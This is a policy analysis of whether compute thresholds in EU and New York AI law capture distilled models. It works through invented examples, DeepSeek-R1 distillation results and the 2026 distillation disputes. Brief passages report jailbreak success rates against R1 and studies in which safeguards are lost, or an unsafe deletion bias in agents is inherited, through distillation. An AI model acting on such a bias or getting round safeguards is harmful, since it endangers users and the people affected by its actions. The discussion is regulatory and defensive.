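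Loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured gains in capability have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

### An invented example

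Suppose a compute screen catches 95% of the dangerous models whose abilities come from large pretraining runs, and 10% of all other dangerous models. Suppose also that there are 200 dangerous models, and that the share relying on large pretraining runs falls over time from 90% to 40%. All these numbers are invented.

| | Earlier mix | Later mix |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous because of large pretraining | 171 of 180 flagged | 76 of 80 flagged |
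| Dangerous for other reasons | 2 of 20 flagged | 12 of 120 flagged |
| All dangerous models | 173 of 200 flagged | 88 of 200 flagged |
| Sensitivity | 86.5% | 44% |

The screen's sensitivity falls by almost half, although neither the threshold nor the screen's accuracy on each kind of model has changed. As a formula,

S = 0.95 × w + 0.10 × (1 − w)

where S is the sensitivity and w is the share of dangerous models that rely on large pretraining runs. Every time w falls by 10 percentage points, S falls by 8.5.

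The number of dangerous models that the screen misses rises from 27 to 112. If there are many thousands of models, an unflagged model is now about four times as likely to be dangerous as before. A regulator who is still as reassured by the absence of a flag is making the same mistake as the doctor who relies on the hospital study.

The screen already catches most dangerous models with large pretraining runs, so improving it there would barely help. Even if a lower threshold caught all of them, sensitivity in the later mix would rise only from 44% to 46%. Catching 50% of the other dangerous models, instead of 10%, would raise it to 68%.

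The earlier mix also hides how poorly the screen works on those other models. If it had caught 50% of them from the start, its sensitivity then would have been 90.5% instead of 86.5%, a difference that a regulator could easily overlook. In the later mix, the same difference in catch rates determines whether the screen misses most dangerous models or finds two-thirds of them. A good record from the earlier period is therefore weak evidence that the screen will work well in the later one.

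### What it would take to find the real figures

Researchers would need a sample of models chosen without regard to training compute, including many below the threshold. Public databases are a poor source for this. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation.

For each model, researchers would need the compute total under the law's own rules and a record of what else contributed to the model's abilities, including whether it had a teacher model, how much reinforcement learning the developer used, and how much compute customers use for each answer. Developers seldom publish such details. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Many models would also fit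 several categories. Distilled models that were also trained with reinforcement learning, for example, need their own category, or the shares in the average will add up to more than 100%.

Even a full record would not show how much each ingredient contributed. Developers could find out by training versions of a model, each with one ingredient removed, but this is very costly at the frontier. Erben and colleagues call experiments on algorithmic efficiency prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could set aside resources for them.

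Someone would then have to test every model in the sample for dangerous abilities, without knowing how much compute was used to train it. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a medical test can look better than it is unless doctors interpret the test result and establish the true diagnosis independently of each other. The models that the threshold did not flag would need testing too, because any dangerous models it missed are among them.

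The sample might still contain too few dangerous models for a precise estimate. Suppose researchers found ten such models that did not rely on large pretraining runs, and the threshold had flagged one of them. The sample catch rate would be 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to about 45%. On the existing evidence, sensitivity has probably fallen, but we can't tell whether it is closer to 86.5% or 44%.

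### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Usher-Smith and colleagues attribute much of the spectrum effect to errors near a cutoff. A patient whose true blood sugar is just above the level that defines diabetes may test just below it, so the test mostly misses mild cases. Similarly, a model whose true training compute is just above the threshold may be reported just below it. A structural miss is more like an advanced tumor that releases no CEA, which even a more precise CEA test would not find.

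Medicine also has better reference tests, which establish whether a patient really has the disease. The dipstick study counted a patient as infected if the urine culture grew more than 100,000 colonies of bacteria per milliliter. This cutoff is a convention, like the blood sugar level that defines diabetes, but it let the laboratory sort patients consistently. No agreed test exists for a dangerous model. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk poorly understood, and they recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A screen could find nearly all of those and still miss most of the models that could help someone make a weapon. Any figure for a screen's sensitivity should therefore state what the screen was meant to find.

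The biggest difference is that developers choose how to build their models and know where the threshold is, whereas patients do not choose their disease. Doping control may be a closer parallel, since athletes have a reason to switch to drugs that the test can't detect. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds push developers towards methods that need less compute, and that each legal definition gives them a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of counting compute.

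In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies voluntarily adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan raised a similar concern in reply, saying that limits on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Companies could also make their loss figures look worse with almost no effort, without weakening the model. Training compute is harder to manipulate this way, but a limit on it gives developers a similar reason to change methods.

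A regulator cannot predict the effect of a stricter threshold by assuming that the mix of models will stay the same, because developers can respond to the change. In the invented example, suppose the regulator lowers the threshold enough to catch every dangerous model with a large pretraining run. If this leads some developers to switch methods, so that w falls from 40% to 35%, the stricter rule would reduce sensitivity from 44% to 41.5%.

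How strongly developers respond to the law is unknown, and they have other reasons to use less compute. Epoch AI says distillation has spread because smaller models are usually faster and cheaper to run. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than an attempt to avoid regulation. A developer's motive matters when a regulator is deciding whether to blame it, but the screen's sensitivity falls with w whatever the motive.

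## Distilled models trained on a larger model's outputs

A student model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, so how much a threshold misses depends on how much ability the student can gain from the teacher and how little compute that takes.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. They noted that an image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label. Shown a BMW, a good classifier gives nearly all the probability to "BMW", but it still gives "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot". Ordinary training data contain only the correct label. A student model trained on the teacher's probabilities learns more from each picture because they also show which things resemble each other.

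The probabilities of wrong labels are often so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called temperature. The classifier computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where pᵢ is the probability of label i and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 1. At T = 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%. At T = 5, they are 65%, 24% and 11%. The order is the same, but the differences between the wrong labels are now large enough to learn from.

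The student trains at the same raised temperature, on a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − λ) × L(label) + λ × T² × L(teacher)

L(label) measures how badly the student predicts the correct label at a temperature of 1, L(teacher) measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ balances the two. The factor T² compensates for the teacher's weaker influence on the student's parameters at higher temperatures. After training, the temperature returns to 1.

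On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained alone had none of the usual protections against overfitting. More surprisingly, a distilled network trained without any images of 3s recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the researchers had corrected its bias against that label.

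In a language model, the labels are tokens, and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who has the teacher's parameters can compute these probabilities, but customers of a closed model usually receive only its text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. This form of distillation therefore suits developers who own the teacher or have downloaded an open one.

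### Learning from the teacher's text

The other form needs only the teacher's answers. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest token by token. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) calls distillation a dominant low-cost route to specialized ability, and notes that developers routinely distill from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

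A model can learn much more from traces than from answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. The same model scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers without the working. Training on summaries of the traces also helped, but less than training on the full traces.

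Some companies now hide their models' reasoning traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. Hiding traces makes a model harder to copy, but customers still need to see its answers, and often some explanation.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company made R1, a reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. It then fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. The teacher model generated several solutions to each, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. The other samples covered general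 tasks such as writing and factual questions.

DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning to train the students. To test whether it would have worked as well as distillation, DeepSeek took the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student and trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

| Test | GPT-4o | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
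| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32.9% | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test than the one trained with reinforcement learning. That training ran for more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts at each, or over 5 million attempts in all. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

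Distillation hardly changed the student's compute total. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. Taking 11 billion tokens as a middle figure, the design-based formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the base model used here, that would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation added roughly 0.06%, and the total is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

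Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would not have changed the outcome here, because the teacher also took relatively little compute to train. Adding the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 brings the total to only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the compute needed for fine-tuning depends on the student's size and the length of the samples, so it would have been just as low if the samples had come from a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

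### How much compute distillation saves

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) advised the United States and the EU to assume that reusing an existing model, through distillation or related methods, could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. On that estimate, a student model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the model trained from scratch would exceed the EU's threshold. They warned that these early estimates came from experiments not designed to measure savings.

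A more careful study found that the saving depends on the student, the teacher and what one counts. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from full probabilities, and the researchers fitted a formula to their loss on ordinary text. In simplified form, it is

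L(student) = L(teacher) + G × (A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ)ᶜ

where N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, a, b and c are constants. The added term shrinks as the student grows or sees more data. G depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. A better teacher has a lower loss but is harder to imitate, so G rises. Beyond a certain point, the rise in G outweighs the lower loss, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

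When a suitable teacher already exists and compute is limited, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does. Ordinary training catches up once the student has enough compute, and larger students need more compute to reach that point. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer trains a teacher just to produce one student, and the teacher's training is counted, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total compute. Distillation therefore saves compute by reusing a teacher that has already been trained, and the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train that teacher.

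These results concern loss, which can be a poor guide to ability in reasoning models, so we can't infer from them how much compute it would take to match the R1 students without a teacher. DeepSeek's failed attempt to match them by reinforcement learning suggests that, for some abilities, training without a teacher could take well over ten times as much compute, but one comparison isn't enough to establish a figure.

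Results from October 2026 are a bigger problem for compute thresholds, because the student model isn't trained at all. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write notes on its methods for smaller models to consult. With the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.707 on a test of spatial reasoning, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.647 without them and cost more to run. Haiku also matched Sonnet at joining tables of data. The notes also helped a model from another company, raising Qwen3.5-27B's combined score on four tasks from 0.730 to 0.800.

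In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) compared a teacher model's and a student model's attempts at the same tasks, identified where they diverged, and wrote the lessons into a document for the student to read. This closed 75–95% of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles.

Both methods improved performance on a few kinds of task, so they are not evidence that a small model can acquire a large one's general ability by reading its notes. But Haiku has the same parameters and training compute with or without the notes, so a regulator could not tell whether Haiku had the notes even by counting every operation used to train it and its teacher.

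### Where students fall short

Gains from distillation can be narrow. The smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, scoring 28.9% on AIME, but did much worse than GPT-4o in science (33.8% against 49.9%) and programming (16.9% against 32.9%). The student in *The Distillation Game* improved greatly on school arithmetic, but on MATH, a harder set of problems, training on traces raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

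A student's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. Among the R1 students built on Qwen models, AIME scores rose from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. *Rec-Distill* (2026) found the same pattern in recommendation models, which choose what to show a user. Small students still improved, but they gained less of the teacher's advantage as the gap in size grew. The starting model matters too, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME. A model with a few billion parameters is therefore unlikely to match a frontier teacher on all tasks, though it may come close on a single task.

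Students may also copy a teacher's style more than its ability. A model can learn to lay out a proof or sound like an expert without learning to get the content right, and a benchmark that resembles the training samples may not reveal this. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 took this view of unauthorized distillation, stating that the resulting models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". *The best Chinese LLMs offer* also suggests, as a conjecture, that Chinese models may generalize less well to unseen tasks.

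Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes the memorandum and replies that its claim was right a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently. His counterexample is the cybersecurity ability of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. If he is right, the exception is in a field that is one of the main concerns of the American state laws.

### Whether dangerous abilities and safeguards carry over

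Skill in mathematics and programming passes from teacher to student. None of the experiments above tested whether students learn to help with weapons or cyberattacks, so any claim about those abilities is an inference. That inference is reasonable for cyberattacks, which depend heavily on programming, but weaker for biological weapons, at least for very small students, which lacked much of R1's knowledge of science.

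Removing dangerous material from the student's training data might not prevent the student from learning it from the teacher. The digit classifier learned to recognize 3s from the probabilities its teacher assigned to images of other digits. That was a tiny network with ten labels, though, and the result may not apply to knowledge of pathogens.

Safeguards seem less likely to survive distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) predicts that illicitly distilled models will probably lose the protections that American companies add against misuse, such as help with bioweapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but details in DeepSeek's paper make the prediction plausible. DeepSeek took the reasoning samples for its distilled models from an intermediate version of R1, before the later training stage meant to make R1 harmless.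 Its breakdown of the samples lists mathematics, code, science, logic and general tasks, with no safety category, though the general samples may have included some safety examples.

Part of R1's safety also came from DeepSeek's separate filter. In DeepSeek's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% of the time with it. Someone who downloads a distilled model and runs it privately has no such filter unless they add one.

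Unsafe behavior can also pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined agents whose teachers had a bias toward unsafe actions such as deleting things. Students with 8 billion parameters, trained on a teacher of the same size, chose deletion 35.5% of the time, against 1.2% for the baseline, though the rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. The effect was smaller but still clear at 32 billion parameters (22.8% against 6.6%). A safety evaluation of the teacher therefore can't replace one of the student, because the student may have the teacher's skills and faults without its restraint.

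### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic describes distillation as legitimate and says frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The disputes of 2026 concern companies accused of training on a competitor's model without permission.

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated nearly 29 million more in about six weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

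*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, attributes 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These counts come from the accusers, and the paper cautions that nobody has independently verified them. Even accurate counts would show only how often certain accounts queried Claude, not whether a developer trained on the answers or how much its model improved.

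Some of the exchanges may have been made to serve the laboratories' customers, whether or not the laboratories also kept them for training. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports a further claim, made in September, that Chinese laboratories diverted their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off its responses as their own.

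Suppose, though, that all 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba became training samples as long as DeepSeek's. That would be about 150 billion tokens. Training a model with DeepSeek-V3's design on them once would take

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP,

about 1% of what V3's pretraining took. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported would thus be almost invisible in the student's compute total. By contrast, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the samples it used to distill R1.

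China's Commerce Ministry says American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in that newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. When American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, outside researchers also objected that evidence was lacking, according to *AI experts blast US claims of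 ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

There is a separate dispute over whether distillation explains much of China's progress. Chinese developers have done well for their budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet SCSP cites scores on Epoch AI's capability index of 158 for Kimi K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5. Distillation could account for part of this performance, but so could good engineering, and SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't separate the two. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's outputs give a student model an efficient start in reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

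A regulator who finds a capable model below the threshold needs to know whether compute thresholds cannot flag that kind of model or whether this threshold is out of date. The regulator cannot tell from the student's compute total, and the best evidence, the logs of who queried the teacher and what they asked, belongs to the teacher's owner. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado raises the same problem with a bill before Congress that would create a public list of companies found to have extracted American models. The list would probably rely on what AI companies disclose, and she wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each name.

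## How much of a teacher model's compute to charge to its student

A regulator who knows that a developer distilled a model from a larger one must still decide how much of the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total. There are at least six possible rules:

- count only the student's own training
- add the compute the teacher used to write the student's training data
- add that compute and all of the teacher's training
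- add that compute and a share of the teacher's training, divided equally among its students
- lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models
- let the student inherit the teacher's legal status, so that the law flags the student whenever the teacher's training compute is above the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the inherited status and the lower threshold for distilled models, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States.

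### One student under six rules

Take an invented student with 8 billion parameters that trains on 10¹² tokens, all of which its teacher wrote. By the design-based formula, its training takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The teacher took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, three times the EU's threshold, and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Writing takes about two operations per parameter instead of six, because the teacher only makes predictions. The student's data therefore take

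2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

to write, about eight times as much as the student's own training.

| Rule | Student's count in FLOP | Flagged at the EU's 10²⁵? | Flagged at the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10²² | no | no |
| Plus writing the data | 4.5 × 10²³ | no | no |
| Plus all the teacher's training | 3.04 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Plus an equal share of the teacher's training | 1.04 × 10²⁵ with three students, 7.9 × 10²⁴ with four | yes, with up to three students | no |
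| Threshold lowered tenfold | 4.5 × 10²³ | no (10²⁴ applies) | no (10²⁵ applies) |
| Inherited status | not needed | yes | no |

No rule flags the student at 10²⁶ FLOP because the teacher is below that threshold. If training the teacher had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, inherited status or a full count of the teacher's training compute would flag the student in the states. The lowered threshold would still not flag it, because that rule does not depend on the teacher's training compute.

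Counting the compute used to generate the data matters more when the developer discards most of that data. If the teacher wrote 25 tokens for every one the developer kept, the total would be just over 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to trigger the EU's threshold without counting any of the teacher's training. Keeping one token in three would be enough to trigger the lowered threshold. A developer that keeps everything could train this student on 20 trillion tokens and still not reach 10²⁴ FLOP from that training alone.

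### Why the two proposals disagree

Pistillo and Villalobos offer the lower threshold and inherited status as two ways to close the same gap, but only inherited status would flag this student. The lower threshold is based on the assumption that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten at most. If so, the student is no more capable than a model trained from scratch with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.5 × 10²⁴ if the student's compute includes writing the training data. Both figures are below the EU's threshold. Inherited status allows for the possibility that the student is as capable as its teacher. That would require distillation to cut the training compute by a factor of 625, or 67 if writing the data is included.

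The evidence for a factor of ten is thin. Pistillo and Villalobos cite TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the language model BERT, and DistilBERT, which is only 40% smaller than BERT. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, LLaMA2-7B. But these figures compare a student's size or compute with its teacher's, so they measure a saving only if the student performs as well as the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos also include a chart that compares distilled and ordinary language models of equal performance, in which the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times.

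The factor of ten has better support in two related methods from reinforcement learning, though neither result is strong evidence about an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. In kickstarting, a new agent learns from an experienced one but can surpass it. One such agent matched ordinary training in 9.58 times fewer steps. In reincarnation, a developer reuses an earlier agent to train its successor. This sped up training by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the earlier agent, but by only 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it.

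It may also be a mistake to estimate an average saving. DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning suggests that the saving in compute can be well over tenfold for some reasoning abilities, even in students that are weaker than their teachers overall. The lower threshold therefore makes more sense for the EU, which looks for models that match the most advanced ones in general. Inherited status fits the state laws better, because they are aimed at models such as a student that has learned a single dangerous skill.

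### What the EU counts

The EU counts the compute used to train the student and, if the training data stay private, the compute used to generate them. It doesn't count the teacher's training, because paragraph 122 of the European Commission's guidelines lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the things that providers need not include. The law firm DLA Piper wrote instead that the count for distilled and quantized versions of a model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original.

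DLA Piper seems right about quantized versions, which are copies of a model that store its parameters less precisely. Those parameters still come from the original training run, whereas a distilled student normally has parameters of its own.

Some developers make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one, then distill the large model into what remains. Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, providers who start from existing parameters should include the compute used to train them. On a plain reading, building the hypothetical student this way would raise its total from 4.5 × 10²³ to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it ended up no more capable. The guidelines do not specify whether a student that keeps a small fraction of the teacher's parameters may count only the same fraction of the teacher's training compute.

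In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had put out a draft for comment. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, whether or not the data were public, and didn't mention the training of parent models in distillation. The final text excluded the compute for both public synthetic data and parent models, and both changes favored developers.

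The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. That is fair to a developer whose web data happens to include some chatbot answers. But the exclusion also appears to cover text that a developer generates for its own model and then publishes. If the developer of the invented student kept one token in 25 and then published everything the teacher had written, including the rejected text, the student would be the same but its total would fall from just over 10²⁵ to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

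The final guidelines also changed the test for whether the student is a general-purpose model. The draft presumed that any model able to generate text was general-purpose if its training compute exceeded 10²² FLOP. The final version raised this threshold to 10²³ FLOP and counts toward it only compute that directly adjusts the model's own parameters. The hypothetical student, at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, is above the old threshold but below the new one. Unless the Commission made an exception, the student could therefore fall outside the systemic-risk rules regardless of how much compute its teacher used.

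The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final word on the AI Act, could read it differently. If a developer trained a teacher solely to produce one student, someone could argue that the teacher's training was meant to enhance the student's capabilities and so counts toward the student's total under the recital on cumulative compute.

### New York's distillation clause

New York came closest to writing into law that a distilled model inherits its teacher's status. The first version of its Assembly bill, from March 2025, defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, or one made by distilling such a model. This definition set no minimum cost for the distilled model. The bill separately defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model costing over $5 million and had spent over $100 million on frontier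 models in total.

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), moved the $5 million minimum into the distillation clause, so a student that cost less no longer counted as a frontier model. Cooley's summary of the original law still puts the $5 million in the definition of a large developer, as the first version did.

The invented student would have fallen far below the act's $5 million minimum, which counted only the cost of the final training run at average cloud prices. By a 2024 estimate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $7 million, so $5 million would pay for about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same price per operation, training the student would cost about $34,000, and generating its data would cost another $280,000, if that counted at all. The clause would therefore have missed this student even if its teacher had been a frontier model. To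 reach the minimum, the developer would have had to train the student on about 150 trillion tokens.

The definition of distillation left other gaps. It covered only supervised learning that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". DeepSeek-V3 learned from R1, but this wouldn't have counted because the two models are the same size. Giving a small model written notes from a large one wouldn't have counted either, because it involves no training. If a developer distilled twice, the clause didn't cover the second student, however much it had learned, because its teacher had to qualify as a frontier model through its own compute and cost.

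The act's duties applied only to large developers. A company that only distilled other firms' models would have needed to train about 20 student models at the minimum cost to reach the $100 million threshold. The clause would therefore mostly have covered cheaper versions that companies made of their own frontier models, not the kind of distillation that Anthropic and OpenAI complained about in 2026.

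Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Two weeks later, *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker in the National Law Review, wrongly predicted that the distillation clause would remain but apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the amendment passed the legislature on 11 March 2026. Hochul signed it later that month.

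The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals and replaces the whole 2025 article. The new definitions no longer mention distillation. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, in a copy checked on 14 November 2026, has the same wording.

A regulator probably could not use the remaining text to count the teacher's compute. The count includes "other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier foundation model, but training a separate student does not modify the teacher. A court would probably also notice that the legislature removed an express distillation clause. The legislature could restore that clause. From 2028, the new state office that administers the law must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends.

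### Double counting

If ten students each count all 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the same teacher's training, their totals add up to more than 3 × 10²⁶, although the developer trained the teacher only once. Counting the same training ten times would be a serious mistake in a survey of how much compute the industry uses. It matters much less in a screen, where each total is meant to indicate what one model might be able to do, because one student's learning from the teacher doesn't reduce what the others can learn from it.

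Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students makes the total correct but weakens the threshold as a screen. The EU would flag each of three students. If the developer then trained a fourth, all four would fall below the threshold, although the original three had not changed. A developer could train an extra student just to avoid being flagged.

Dividing the teacher's training compute by the amount of text it writes would be harder to exploit, but would count almost none of that compute toward the student. Suppose the teacher writes 10¹⁵ tokens over its lifetime for all its users. The student's 10¹² tokens are a thousandth of that, so the student's share of the teacher's training compute is 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than the student's own training took.

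The full count has the opposite fault. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters and a tiny spam filter would both have totals of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they had the same teacher. Inherited status doesn't separate them either. In the EU, the spam filter would not be flagged because it isn't general-purpose, but a weak chatbot would stay flagged until its provider showed that it was far behind the most advanced models. This burden is tolerable for a first screen if the provider can meet it cheaply.

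### Teachers of unknown size

Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so a student's developer may be unable to apply the full count. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. For example, Nesov's revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models moved them across the state threshold.

Counting the compute used to write the data requires a different undisclosed figure, the number of parameters the teacher uses for each token. If the developer can say only that this number is between 50 billion and 500 billion, writing 10¹² tokens took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. That range is far too wide for the Commission's 30% margin.

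The AI Office's draft guidelines acknowledged that a provider who used another company's model, or bought a finished dataset, might not know how much compute went into the data or how many answers were rejected. Such a provider could make a reasonable estimate and document its method. The Commission left this passage out of the section on estimating compute in the final guidelines. Providers must now rely on the general 30% margin and still document their assumptions.

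Inherited status depends only on whether the teacher is above the threshold. The Commission could let students' developers check this by publishing the names of the models that providers have notified it about. In New York and California, a student's developer could often look for the teacher's transparency report.

An unreleased teacher would not be detected this way. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. They would still have the student inherit the teacher's status, but they recognize that this depends on regulators checking for unreleased models. New York's law gives regulators a starting point. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. Large frontier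 developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state could ask which students came from those models, although the law does not currently require developers to say.

### Open models and small developers

If a teacher's parameters are public, anyone can work out how much compute it took to write the data, but the number of possible students is a problem. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Most of these are probably not distilled models in the relevant sense, but they give some idea of how many people might have legal duties if a popular open model passed its status to every student.

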